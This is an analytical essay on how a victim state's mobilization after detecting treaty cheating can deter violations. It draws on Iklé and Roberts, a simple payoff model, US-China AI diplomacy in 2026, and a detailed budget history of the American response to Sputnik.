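# Mobilization after detection: how the victim state's response can make cheating on an agreement costly

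## What a cheater risks when it is caught

An arms-control agreement is a promise between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons or military activities. Some cap the number of weapons, as the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile launchers. Others ban a class of weapon, such as biological weapons, or an activity, such as nuclear test explosions. The parties are usually rivals and remain rivals after signing. They sign because each expects to be safer, or at least to spend less, if both hold back than if neither does.

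The same bargain gives each of them a reason to break it. A weapon is worth most to a state whose rival has given it up, so the more faithfully one side complies, the more the other can gain by secretly continuing its program. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may also start a hidden program out of fear, as insurance. And some governments never meant to comply. Brad Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, writes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) that the record of four decades of agreements "amply demonstrates" this. From here on, the cheater is the state that secretly does what an agreement forbids, and the victim state is the party that kept the agreement and is disadvantaged by the cheating.

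Governments have put most of their effort against cheating into detecting it. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) reports that the largest single American research investment in arms control was Project Vela, a Defense Department program on ways of detecting nuclear tests, with a budget of $60 million in one year. Finkelstein writes that inspection gives the victim of a violation a chance to seek redress, can reassure the parties that all is well, and deters cheating through the threat of detection and the reprisals that would follow. Deterrence depends heavily on those reprisals, because even perfect inspection deters nobody if little happens after detection.

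### Iklé's question

Fred Charles Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He brought the argument to a wider public in *After Detection – What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Even if inspectors made detection very likely, he wrote, a government might still cheat because it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Anyone designing an agreement therefore has to study how a cheater might escape the penalty as well as how it might avoid detection.

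People who remember the question at all, Roberts notes, tend to take it as rhetorical, and opponents of arms control have used it to suggest that agreements between enemies are a delusion. That is an odd fate for it, since Iklé went on to head the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He also had answers. In the 1960 memorandum he discussed four things that can follow when a violation comes to light:

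1. a reaction by world opinion;
2. a political reaction by the injured country;
3. military measures by which the injured country restores the situation that would have existed without an agreement;
4. military and political measures that go beyond this restoration.

Iklé doubted that outrage abroad would quickly lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator, and wrote that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short".

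Iklé thought somewhat better of political and economic sanctions, with reservations. He expected them to influence a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, though an adventurous government is more likely to cheat. He also expected them to weaken over time, because once the evidence is in, the violation is an accomplished fact, and the injured government has other business with the violator that may look more promising than punishing it. International organizations could help keep up the will to punish, but the violator could also exploit their weaknesses. In Roberts's account of the 1961 article, Iklé concluded that political and economic sanctions would probably not work unless backed by military ones.

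### Heads you lose, tails we're even

The milder military response is restoration, which only returns the victim state to where it would have been without the agreement. For example, if two states stop testing nuclear weapons and one is caught testing in secret, the other resumes its own tests. This seems natural and proportionate, but Roberts reports that Iklé expected it to deter rather little. Iklé put the cheater's view of the gamble as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater risks only a return to the open competition that preceded the agreement, and it gains a lasting advantage if nobody notices or the victim state fails to respond.

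Whether detection leaves the two sides even depends on how fast the victim state can make up lost ground. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote in his foreword to *Arms Control*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, that neither superpower "will for long lag behind the other in developing any new weapon" (Wiesner 1960). He was complaining about the arms race, in which the Soviets had matched every American advance, but his remark also implied that a cheater's lead would be short.

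Where a technology moves faster, restoration is harder, and two descriptions of it no longer mean the same thing. Roberts describes it as a return to the military situation before the agreement. The 1960 memorandum describes a more demanding version, the situation that would have existed without any agreement. Suppose an agreement halts work for two years, but one side secretly continues. If the victim state then restarts at its old pace, it begins where it stopped, two years behind where it would have been. The cheater comes out ahead even when it is caught, so restoration deters cheating even less than Iklé feared.

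He argued that a proven violation should change how the injured countries see the violator. It would remove their doubts about whether the violator's intentions are peaceful, so they would stop relying on negotiated restraint and spend more on arms to deter the attack they now fear. A government contemplating a violation would then have to weigh any short-term gain against a long-term military setback.

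Iklé wrote that countries that want to prevent violations through this threat must show their "evident determination to make a double sacrifice". They must be ready to carry a heavier economic burden for defense and to accept the risk of a sharper military competition. Because the victim state would bear both sacrifices despite having done nothing wrong, it has every reason to promise such a response beforehand but many reasons to reconsider once a violation has occurred. A cheater that understands this will discount the promise. Roberts finds Iklé "clearly pessimistic" about whether the whole program would succeed in the Cold War.

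### What Roberts changed in the picture

Forty years later, Roberts asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held. Iklé had looked almost solely at a ban on nuclear tests. Since then the United States had joined more than thirty arms-control measures, which brought bodies and procedures that Iklé did not foresee: review conferences, standing commissions where the parties could raise complaints, international inspectorates, and the UN Security Council as a last resort. Sanctions had also improved. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea's leaders toward the decisions Washington wanted. Roberts thought the outlook depended on whether the major powers had enough of a stake in the treaties to act together against a violator.

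Other changes Roberts lists make punishment less likely, and one of them concerns evidence. Iklé had said that proof of a violation must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", and Roberts thinks Iklé underestimated how hard that would be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, an accusation known as the Yellow Rain charge. The administration failed to win support, and many friendly governments came away doubting American evidence in general. Roberts adds that allies often find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in imposing penalties.

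Who a violation endangers has also changed. During the Cold War, a serious Soviet violation could threaten the survival of the United States. In a treaty with a hundred members, a violation may endanger two or three of them and leave the rest indifferent. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and East Asian states cared just as little about Iraq's compliance.

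The mechanisms Roberts describes mostly serve to investigate violations and organize collective penalties. They do less to support Iklé's other idea, that a single injured rival might respond by becoming much stronger. That response requires one capable government that feels directly threatened rather than a coalition, so the spread of large multilateral treaties affects it less. Doubtful evidence is still a serious obstacle, because a government that needs its legislature to fund a build-up must first convince legislators that the violation happened.

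### Mobilization, and what it is not

Mobilization here means a response to cheating that goes beyond restoration. The victim state commits more money, people and industrial capacity than it would have without the cheating. The best-known surge of this general kind is the American one after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, although the launch was neither secret cheating nor a breach of any treaty.

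A government that restarts a suspended program with its old budget and staff has restored the program but has not mobilized. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. A victim state that paused its program for two years can only reach the point where it would have been by working faster than it used to for a while, and a program built to catch up may not slow down once it has.

Mobilization increases the victim state's own strength, so the cheater may keep everything it has built and still end up worse off because its rival has built more. Sanctions instead take something away from the cheater, such as trade, credit or standing, and leave the victim state's own program unchanged. Sabotage also targets the cheater, by damaging the forbidden project. Mobilization is narrower than the last item on Iklé's list, which includes political steps such as giving up on negotiated restraint altogether.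 Those steps may make a build-up possible, but a government can denounce a treaty without building anything.

### The cheater's arithmetic

A simple calculation makes the difference between these responses easier to see. Count the cheater's payoff from keeping the agreement as zero, and let

- *G* be the gain from a violation that nobody detects in time;
- *p* be the probability of detection;
- *C* be the cost of detection when the victim state does not mobilize, which includes sanctions, lost reputation and the loss of whatever the agreement was worth to the cheater.

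Without mobilization, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *C*

In Iklé's coin toss, *C* is zero, so the payoff is (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is positive for every *p* below 1. Even if inspectors catch 99 violations out of 100, cheating still has a small positive expected value. This result is probably too strong, because when the agreement collapses the cheater loses the savings or security that it signed for. *C* is therefore rarely exactly zero, even if the victim state only restores its position.

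Now add two more quantities. Let *q* be the probability that, after detection, the victim state mounts a larger effort and the effort bears fruit in time. Let *M* be the harm to the cheater from facing a rival strengthened in that way. The expected payoff becomes

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × (*C* + *q* × *M*)

In an example with invented numbers, a state gains 100 from cheating and has a 60 percent chance of being detected. The ordinary loss from detection is 30, and the harm from the victim's mobilization is 100.

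| What the cheater expects after detection | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration, at no cost to the cheater | 0.4 × 100 | +40 |
| Restoration, plus sanctions and the loss of the agreement | 40 − 0.6 × 30 | +22 |
| The same, with a 50 percent chance of successful mobilization | 22 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 | −8 |
| The same, with a 20 percent chance of successful mobilization | 22 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 | +10 |

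A government that ignores mobilization expects to gain 22 by cheating, so it cheats. If it thinks the victim has a 50 percent chance of mobilizing successfully, it expects to lose 8 by cheating, so it complies. It would break even if that chance were about 37 percent.

The threat of mobilization can also replace some inspection. With these numbers and no chance of mobilization, inspectors would need to catch about 77 percent of violations to remove the incentive to cheat. With an even chance of mobilization, they would need to catch only 56 percent. This would be useful wherever inspection is difficult or intrusive, provided the threat is real.

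The formula overstates the cheater's risk by treating every detected violation as a failure. If the cheater is already so far ahead that the victim state can't catch up, it loses very little from detection and keeps most of *G*. The formula also leaves out what the victim state must sacrifice to respond, although this strongly affects *q*. A government reluctant to make Iklé's double sacrifice has a low *q*, even if it condemns the violation angrily.

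*M* also depends on the cheater's beliefs. A government that cheats out of fear, convinced that its rival is secretly racing, sees little extra harm in provoking an effort it thinks is already under way. The threat of mobilization should work best on a cheater that believes its rival is complying and hopes to exploit this.

### Why the cost is hidden

Treaties provide for meetings, inspections and complaints, and sometimes for penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its members to sell certain chemicals to states that have not joined. A prospective cheater can read such clauses and estimate the losses they would cause. It can't estimate the size of a mobilization this way, because nobody has yet decided how many billions the victim state would add to its budget or how many engineers it would hire.

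Even the victim state may be unable to predict how it would respond. Its response could depend on who is in office, how the news breaks, whether the legislature believes it, and whether industry has room to expand. The victim's current budgets and speeches were made under the agreement, so they may be a poor guide to what it would do after the shock of discovering the cheating. A cheater could underestimate the response, or it could expect a mobilization that never comes.

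The prospect of a large loss deters a cheater only if the cheater can see it beforehand, so Iklé was right to write of "evident" determination. Suppose, with the payoffs in the table, that the true chance of successful mobilization is 50 percent but the cheater believes it is 20 percent. The cheater goes ahead because it expects a gain of 10, when the true expectation is a loss of 8. If the victim then mobilizes successfully, both sides get the arms race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

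### Four premises

For mobilization to make cheating unattractive, four things have to be true.

1. The violation becomes known to those who can mobilize. There is a difference here between detection, the moment when the victim state's government has convincing evidence, and exposure, the moment when the public and the legislature learn of the violation. Exposure may come much later than detection, or never. A government can start some work quietly on secret evidence, but a large build-up usually needs money that a legislature must vote.
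2. The knowledge produces a larger effort. Those who learn of the violation might also deny it, negotiate over it, impose sanctions and leave it there, or do nothing.
3. The effort yields progress before the cheater's head start becomes decisive. The head start is the progress the cheater makes before the victim state resumes work. It grows during the detection delay, from the start of cheating to detection, and again during the response delay, from detection until the victim state is making progress again. It becomes decisive when the cheater reaches a capability at which the other side can no longer answer its lead.
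4. The cheater foresees all this when it decides whether to cheat.

The probability *q* in the formula is the chance that the conditions of exposure, effort and timing are all met. If each has an 80 percent chance, given that the ones before it have been met, *q* is about 51 percent, and in the example cheating is not worthwhile. If the chance of arriving in time drops to 50 percent while the other two stay at 80, *q* falls to 32 percent and cheating becomes worthwhile again, so a low chance of meeting one condition is enough to remove the deterrent. Foresight matters in a different way, because the cheater acts on its own estimate of *q* rather than the true value.

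Historical cases bear on each premise, but few bear on all of them. For example, a rival's open success can test whether alarm produces effort, but it provides little evidence about secret violations.

### Artificial intelligence and the state of diplomacy

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until its outputs improve. Training the strongest models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, housed in data centers. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip. An agreement to restrain AI might cap the compute that goes into a single model or ban some kinds of training. A covert project would then be AI development that one party hides from the others.

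Such an agreement would share a difficulty that Roberts saw in the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The activity they forbid resembles permitted civilian work and can take place in private facilities, and states hold considerable latent military capability in ordinary industry. The same is true of data centers. But the most likely rivals are two powers that each feel directly threatened by the other's progress, which is closer to the Cold War that Iklé described than to the large, half-interested coalitions that Roberts had in mind.

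No agreement between the United States and China limits AI development today. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

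The American and Chinese texts even call the technology by different names. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, which the White House said both sides had agreed to use. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it with the Chinese State Council's version, which uses "AI". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue and in the same statement warned against any drift "toward global governance".

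Expectations for the November talks were modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the United States and China would share methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan did not commit either side to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

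Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He said both leaders accepted that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

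Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work in practice. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI and does not restrict training, so a secret training project would not break it. News coverage through the end of November described no separate session of the dialogue.

Competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Bessent told interviewers that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

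## How the United States responded to Sputnik

The American surge after Sputnik gave rise to the stock phrase "Sputnik moment", which commentators used again in 2025 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Budget figures exist for every year before and after the launch, so the surge is a good case for testing whether alarm leads a country to increase its effort, how quickly, and how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

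### The launch and its reception

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. It weighed 184 pounds and circled the earth every ninety minutes, and its radio signals were easy to pick up. The launch was not a complete surprise, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), because both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a program of scientific cooperation that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. But Americans had assumed theirs would be first. Many also concluded that a rocket able to lift a satellite could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

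President Dwight Eisenhower tried to play down the launch. His press secretary said the United States had never thought of its satellite program as a race, and five days after the launch Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Senate Democrats disagreed. Stuart Symington of Missouri called the launch proof of growing Soviet superiority in missiles, blamed the administration's budget cuts and demanded an investigation.

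The Army could have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union did. On the day Sputnik went up, Wernher von Braun, who directed the Army's missile agency, told the incoming secretary of defense that he could launch a satellite in sixty days. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary, then confirmed to Eisenhower that the Army's Redstone rocket could have launched one a year or more earlier. The administration had instead chosen Vanguard, a new rocket built by the Navy's research laboratory, so that the satellite project would not interfere with the development of military missiles.

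Things got worse for Eisenhower that autumn. On November 3 the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, six times as heavy as the first, with a dog aboard. On December 6, the American Vanguard rocket exploded on its launchpad on live television.

Historians disagree about how frightened the public was. Robert Divine approved of Eisenhower's restraint but faulted him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic. In his account, politicians and journalists created the crisis, some because they believed in it and others because they saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. The defense industry and scientists, he says, saw a chance to get more government money.

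A survey by pollster Claude Robinson fits Mieczkowski's view better. Of the Americans surveyed, 95 percent knew about Sputnik, but 40 percent had given it no serious thought. Four in five believed the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union, or soon would be. Robinson added some of the data after the first American satellite reached orbit, so the answers may understate how alarmed people were in October. Still, the American response does not seem to have required a frightened majority. The people who voted on budgets, or lobbied for them, were alarmed or found it useful to sound alarmed.

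### What the government did, and when

The first changes were organizational. On November 7, Eisenhower announced that James Killian, the president of MIT, would become his full-time science adviser, and that a single director in the Defense Department would oversee all missile development. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on November 25. On January 27, 1958, Eisenhower sent Congress a plan for federal aid to science education. Four days later an Army rocket derived from the Redstone put Explorer, the first American satellite, into orbit.

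In February the Defense Department placed all military space work under a new body, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing with one another. Eisenhower at first wanted to keep the whole space program there. When a Republican senator argued for a lunar probe, Eisenhower answered, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Killian and the other science advisers persuaded him to support a civilian agency built on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied flight since 1915. Congress unanimously approved the final bill creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), and Eisenhower signed it on July 29. He signed the National Defense Education Act on September 2.

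NASA was still a fairly small agency when Eisenhower left office. On May 25, 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, and its astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969.

### The budgets, year by year

American fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1957 ended three months before the launch, and fiscal 1959 was the first to begin after it. The table gives spending in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The first column comes from the budget tables of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research and science education. The totals for research and development come from the U.S. Government's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, and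 the NASA figures come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. The NASA figures cover only research and development, and up to 1958 they are for the aeronautics committee that NASA replaced.

| Fiscal year | NSF | NASA research | All nondefense research | All federal research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 8 | 48 | 297 | 1,848 |
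| 1955 | 12 | 43 | 345 | 1,895 |
| 1956 | 16 | 50 | 428 | 2,326 |
| 1957 | 39 | 55 | 577 | 2,711 |
| 1958 | 50 | 72 | 729 | 3,188 |
| 1959 | 133 | 115 | 1,020 | 6,384 |
| 1960 | 159 | 330 | 1,385 | 7,322 |
| 1961 | 175 | 646 | 1,864 | 8,786 |
| 1962 | 261 | 1,143 | 2,747 | 9,837 |
| 1963 | 321 | 2,327 | 4,221 | 11,365 |
| 1964 | 355 | 3,733 | 5,931 | 13,796 |
| 1965 | 416 | 4,555 | 6,763 | 13,840 |
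| 1966 | 466 | 5,350 | 7,821 | 14,918 |

The most dramatic increase in the table, the doubling of total federal research spending between fiscal 1958 and 1959, is also the least trustworthy. Almost all of it came from defense research, which rose by $2.9 billion, from $2.5 billion to $5.4 billion. But *Sputnik and the Race for Space* reports that the whole defense budget rose by only about $2 billion in response to Sputnik and the arguments that followed. Defense research could hardly have grown by more than the whole defense budget unless other defense programs shrank a great deal. The nondefense column is a safer guide, because the Defense Department probably began to count as research some spending that it had previously listed elsewhere.

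NASA's total budget, including construction and administration, rose from $744 million in 1961, less than 1 percent of federal spending, to $5.9 billion in 1966. Distillations' *Sputnik Fever* (2014) puts the 1966 figure at 4.4 percent of the federal budget, which is consistent with total federal spending of about $134 billion that year. The government spent more on NASA that year than on transportation, welfare or education.

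Total federal research spending rose from 0.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 1957 to 2.2 percent in 1964, then gradually declined. Part of the early rise comes from the 1959 figure, which is doubtful.

### How large was the education act?

Blevins (2020) writes in *NSF and postwar US science* that the National Defense Education Act transferred $1 billion to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Some accounts of the act instead give $1.6 billion, which was the estimated cost of the four-year program that Eisenhower proposed in January 1958 and included money for the NSF.

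The U.S. Congress set a yearly funding ceiling for nearly every program in the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*. The ceilings for fiscal years 1959 through 1962 total $822 million.

| Purpose | Four-year ceiling, in millions |
|---|---|
| Laboratory equipment and supervision for school science, mathematics and languages | $300 |
| Low-interest loans to college students | $295 |
| Testing, guidance and training of school counselors | $88 |
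| Language centers, research and teacher institutes | $61 |
| Vocational training for technicians | $60 |
| Research on television and other media in teaching | $18 |
| **Total** | **$822** |

A few items had no fixed sum or fell outside the yearly ceilings. Congress allowed up to $25 million in loans to colleges that could not afford their share of the student loan funds. It also authorized 5,500 graduate fellowships of up to three years, with stipends of $2,000 to $2,400 a year and up to $2,500 a year for the university. If every fellow had stayed for the full term at the highest rate, the fellowships would have cost about $78 million, not counting allowances for dependents. These items bring the total to roughly $925 million, some of it for fellowship payments due after 1962, so "about a billion dollars" is a fair but slightly high description.

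The act authorized spending up to four-year ceilings, but Congress still had to appropriate the money each year. The act was also small next to the space program. In 1966 alone, NASA cost about seven times as much as those ceilings combined.

### What the money bought

Under the act, a student could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in total, at 3 percent interest. Repayment began a year after the student left full-time study and could take ten years. Colleges had to give special consideration to good students who wanted to teach in schools, and to those with ability in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language. A borrower who became a public school teacher could have up to half of the loan canceled, at 10 percent for each year of teaching.

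Eisenhower had asked for 10,000 college scholarships a year. The House removed them and put the $120 million they would have cost into the loan fund. Eisenhower did not mind, as he was uncomfortable with scholarships anyway. The loans continued after the emergency, and in *Public Law 88-665* (1964), Congress raised the authorized loan money to $163 million for fiscal 1965 and $195 million for 1968.

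Under the National Defense Education Act, the federal government paid half the cost of laboratory equipment for schools. The act barred federal officials from controlling the curriculum. New science courses came instead through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid scientists to develop them and ran institutes where teachers could learn the material. NSF education spending rose from $19 million in fiscal 1958 to $61 million in 1959, more than the foundation's entire budget the year before.

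NASA bought hardware, mostly from private companies. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports from NASA's records that the agency's own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while the number of people working for its contractors grew from 30,500 to 376,700. Universities accounted for less than 2 percent of the total. The ten largest contractors, including North American Aviation, Boeing and Grumman, received nearly 70 percent of the contract money in 1965. NASA could expand this fast because it hired the existing aircraft and electronics industry.

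### Did Sputnik cause the surge?

The argument that Sputnik was decisive rests on how Congress treated the president's budget requests for the National Science Foundation before and after the launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), the president asked for $65 million for fiscal 1958, and Congress cut that by a fifth, to $52 million. For fiscal 1959 he asked for more than twice as much, $140 million, and Congress granted $138 million.

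Education is even better evidence. Eisenhower's earlier proposals for federal school aid had run into disputes over racial desegregation, and after the Little Rock crisis in autumn 1957, a school construction bill had little chance in 1958. A bill to promote mathematics and science for national defense passed fairly easily. Blevins calls it the first comprehensive federal education legislation. Eisenhower accepted a larger federal role in schools, a civilian space agency and higher defense spending, none of which he had wanted.

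Many of the plans for improving science education were older than Sputnik. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War, warned in 1945 that the country would be short of scientists and that its schools taught science badly. The National Science Foundation began its teacher institutes in 1954. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to shift their education program toward mathematics and science, because they expected the school construction bill to fail. By the time Folsom presented the plan to the cabinet, Sputnik was in orbit and the plan had a much better chance.

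The NSF's budget was also growing fast before Sputnik. It more than doubled between fiscal 1956 and 1957, from $16 million to $39 million, and its education spending quadrupled. How much Sputnik appears to have sped up this growth depends on the measure. The increase in fiscal 1957 was nearly as large as the one in fiscal 1959 in percentage terms, but much smaller in dollars, at $23 million compared with $83 million.

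Total nondefense research spending, excluding NASA, grew at about the same rate before and after Sputnik. It rose from $249 million in fiscal 1954 to $522 million in 1957 and $1,055 million in 1960, roughly doubling in each three-year period. The 1954 figure omits some categories that the later figures include, which exaggerates the earlier growth. With those categories excluded from every year, spending grew by a factor of about 1.7 before the launch and 1.9 after it.

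No one could identify the year of Sputnik's launch from these figures alone. Sputnik may still have affected ordinary research, since growth might have slowed without it, and doubling a large budget takes more money than doubling a small one.

NASA accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth in nondefense research between fiscal 1957 and 1966, but almost nine-tenths of the agency's own growth came after fiscal 1961. Eisenhower created NASA in response to Sputnik, and Kennedy greatly expanded it after another Soviet success. The race to the moon probably would not have happened without Sputnik, but the 1957 launch probably doesn't account for all of the budget Kennedy requested nearly four years later.

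The surge also faded. Congress gave the NSF more than the president requested in fiscal 1962, but in fiscal 1964 it appropriated only $353 million of the $589 million he requested. NASA's research spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing, and fell in each of the next few years.

The evidence suggests that Sputnik's effects varied by program. In education, it secured the votes in Congress for a plan the administration already had. NSF funding was already growing rapidly, and Sputnik brought a sudden further increase. In space, it led to a new agency and a competition that later presidents and Congresses had to fund. If mobilization is defined strictly as a larger effort than the country would otherwise have made, the space program clearly qualifies, and the education and NSF programs qualify in part.

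### A president who did not want a surge

Eisenhower's resistance shows how much a response can depend on who learns what. Kantor and Whalley note that the American government had intelligence that a Soviet launch was imminent. But it did not speed up Vanguard or switch to the Redstone. The extra money came only after the satellite was in orbit and Congress, the press and the scientific community had reacted.

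Exposure mattered more than detection in this case. The government made no additional effort when it learned in advance about the satellite, but did a good deal more because the public found out. The comparison is imperfect, since Eisenhower didn't consider a scientific satellite dangerous and so had no reason to act on the warning. A president who learned in secret of something he did consider dangerous might respond without public pressure.

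Pressure to spend more on defense was strong in late 1957. A committee that Eisenhower had appointed to study fallout shelters went beyond its instructions and recommended $3 billion to $5 billion more for defense in each of the next five years. Its findings, known as the Gaither Report, reached the newspapers in December. Eisenhower thought spending on that scale would damage the economy on which American security depended. He also had photographs from the U-2, a secret spy plane, showing that the Soviet Union was not deploying long-range missiles the way critics who spoke of a "missile gap" assumed.

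Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, suggested that Eisenhower tell the public about the photographs. That would have quieted Eisenhower's critics, but he refused because it would have exposed the U-2 program. Eisenhower knew the most about the Soviet program and wanted the smallest response, but because he couldn't reveal what he knew, he conceded about $2 billion in spending that he considered unnecessary.

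### What the space race did to the economy

Kantor and Whalley tested whether the last "moonshot" made the whole economy more productive, as people who call for a new one often assume. Simply comparing firms that received NASA contracts with others would mislead, because NASA chose firms that were already strong and might have grown without it. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed to identify places that were suited to space work for reasons unrelated to NASA's choices.

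Declassified CIA assessments of the Soviet space program list the technologies that spaceflight required, as seen from the Soviet side. Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for similar technical language to measure which industries in which counties already had relevant skills when the space race began. They then combined comparisons between places with and without these skills, between space industries and other industries, and between the years before and after 1958. Their data cover 86 urban counties and 19 manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1992. Before 1958 the skilled places had not been growing any faster than the others, which makes it more plausible that NASA's money caused the later difference.

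The favored industries grew by about 35 to 50 percent in employment, output and capital, Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But they did not become measurably more productive, and the benefits did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. Whalley put the extra output at about 30 cents for every dollar spent. Larger benefits did not appear in the 1980s and early 1990s either, when slow-working inventions should have had time to take effect.

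The 2023 working paper estimated $1.60 of extra output per dollar spent, about the same as for ordinary government spending. The published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025, *American Economic Review*), lowers the estimate to $0.30 and describes the economic effects as "only modest". Because the estimate changed so much, readers should treat any single figure with caution. Both versions found that productivity did not rise.

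The study covers only contractors in manufacturing, so it omits research at universities and in NASA's own laboratories, where discoveries of general use may have been more common. It also does not evaluate the student loans or the NSF.

A victim state responding to a rival would mainly want faster progress toward a particular goal rather than broad economic growth, and a cheater would have reason to fear that progress. Kantor described the space program as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas and "sped up the development of those ideas". Florida State University (2026) quotes him as saying that the geopolitical benefits were real. But the country may get little else for its money. Iklé's point about sacrifice holds here too, because a government that expects a surge to pay for itself will probably be disappointed.

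### Fast responses and slow ones

The United States responded faster where more of what it needed already existed. Eisenhower named a science adviser in five weeks, which took little more than a decision. Explorer, the fastest technical success, reached orbit in just under four months because the Army already had a suitable rocket and was now allowed to launch a satellite with it. An earlier version had climbed to 682 miles in September 1956, but officials had warned von Braun beforehand not to put a satellite on it.

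New institutions and laws took longer. ARPA was set up within about four months, while the laws on NASA and education took ten and eleven months. NASA inherited staff and laboratories from the aeronautics committee, so it did not have to start from nothing. The NSF's larger budget became available in the summer of 1958, and the foundation could spend it quickly because the teacher institutes were already running.

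Large-scale engineering took most of a decade. Employment at NASA's contractors peaked in 1965, four years after Kennedy's speech and eight after Sputnik. Patents came later still. The number granted each year for work that NASA owned or funded rose from 21 in 1961 to 256 in 1969.

Training people took the longest. A student who started college on one of the first federal loans in 1959 would normally graduate in 1963. The first graduate fellowships could last until about 1962. A fourteen-year-old who used a new school laboratory in 1959 was unlikely to finish a doctorate before the late 1960s. These programs mattered in a rivalry that lasted decades, but would have come too late to help in a contest that ended within two or three years.

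Sputnik's influence on individual careers could be slower still, and budgets don't measure it. William Davidow, a student in 1957, recalled deciding that he owed it to his country to become a scientist, according to Distillations. By 1973 he was running Intel's microprocessor division. His example gives a sense of the delay, but it can't establish how many others made the same choice.

The United States caught up quickly in satellites. It had successfully launched thirty-one by the end of 1960, and sixteen were still in orbit. But the Soviet Union kept its advantage in heavy rockets through three and a half years of higher American spending, and it put the first person in space in April 1961.

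### Where the analogy breaks down

Sputnik was not a case of cheating, because the Soviet Union had announced that it would launch a satellite and no agreement prohibited it. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite, so there was no delay in detecting it and no dispute about the evidence. By contrast, many governments dismissed the Yellow Rain accusations in the 1980s as American propaganda. The American response to Sputnik is evidence about whether alarm leads to effort, but not about whether a secret violation would be detected.

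No treaty was holding back American missile and satellite programs before Sputnik, and they already had staff, factories and money when it was launched. A country that had kept an agreement to stop such work might first have to rehire its engineers and reopen its test sites, so it could respond more slowly than the United States did in 1958.

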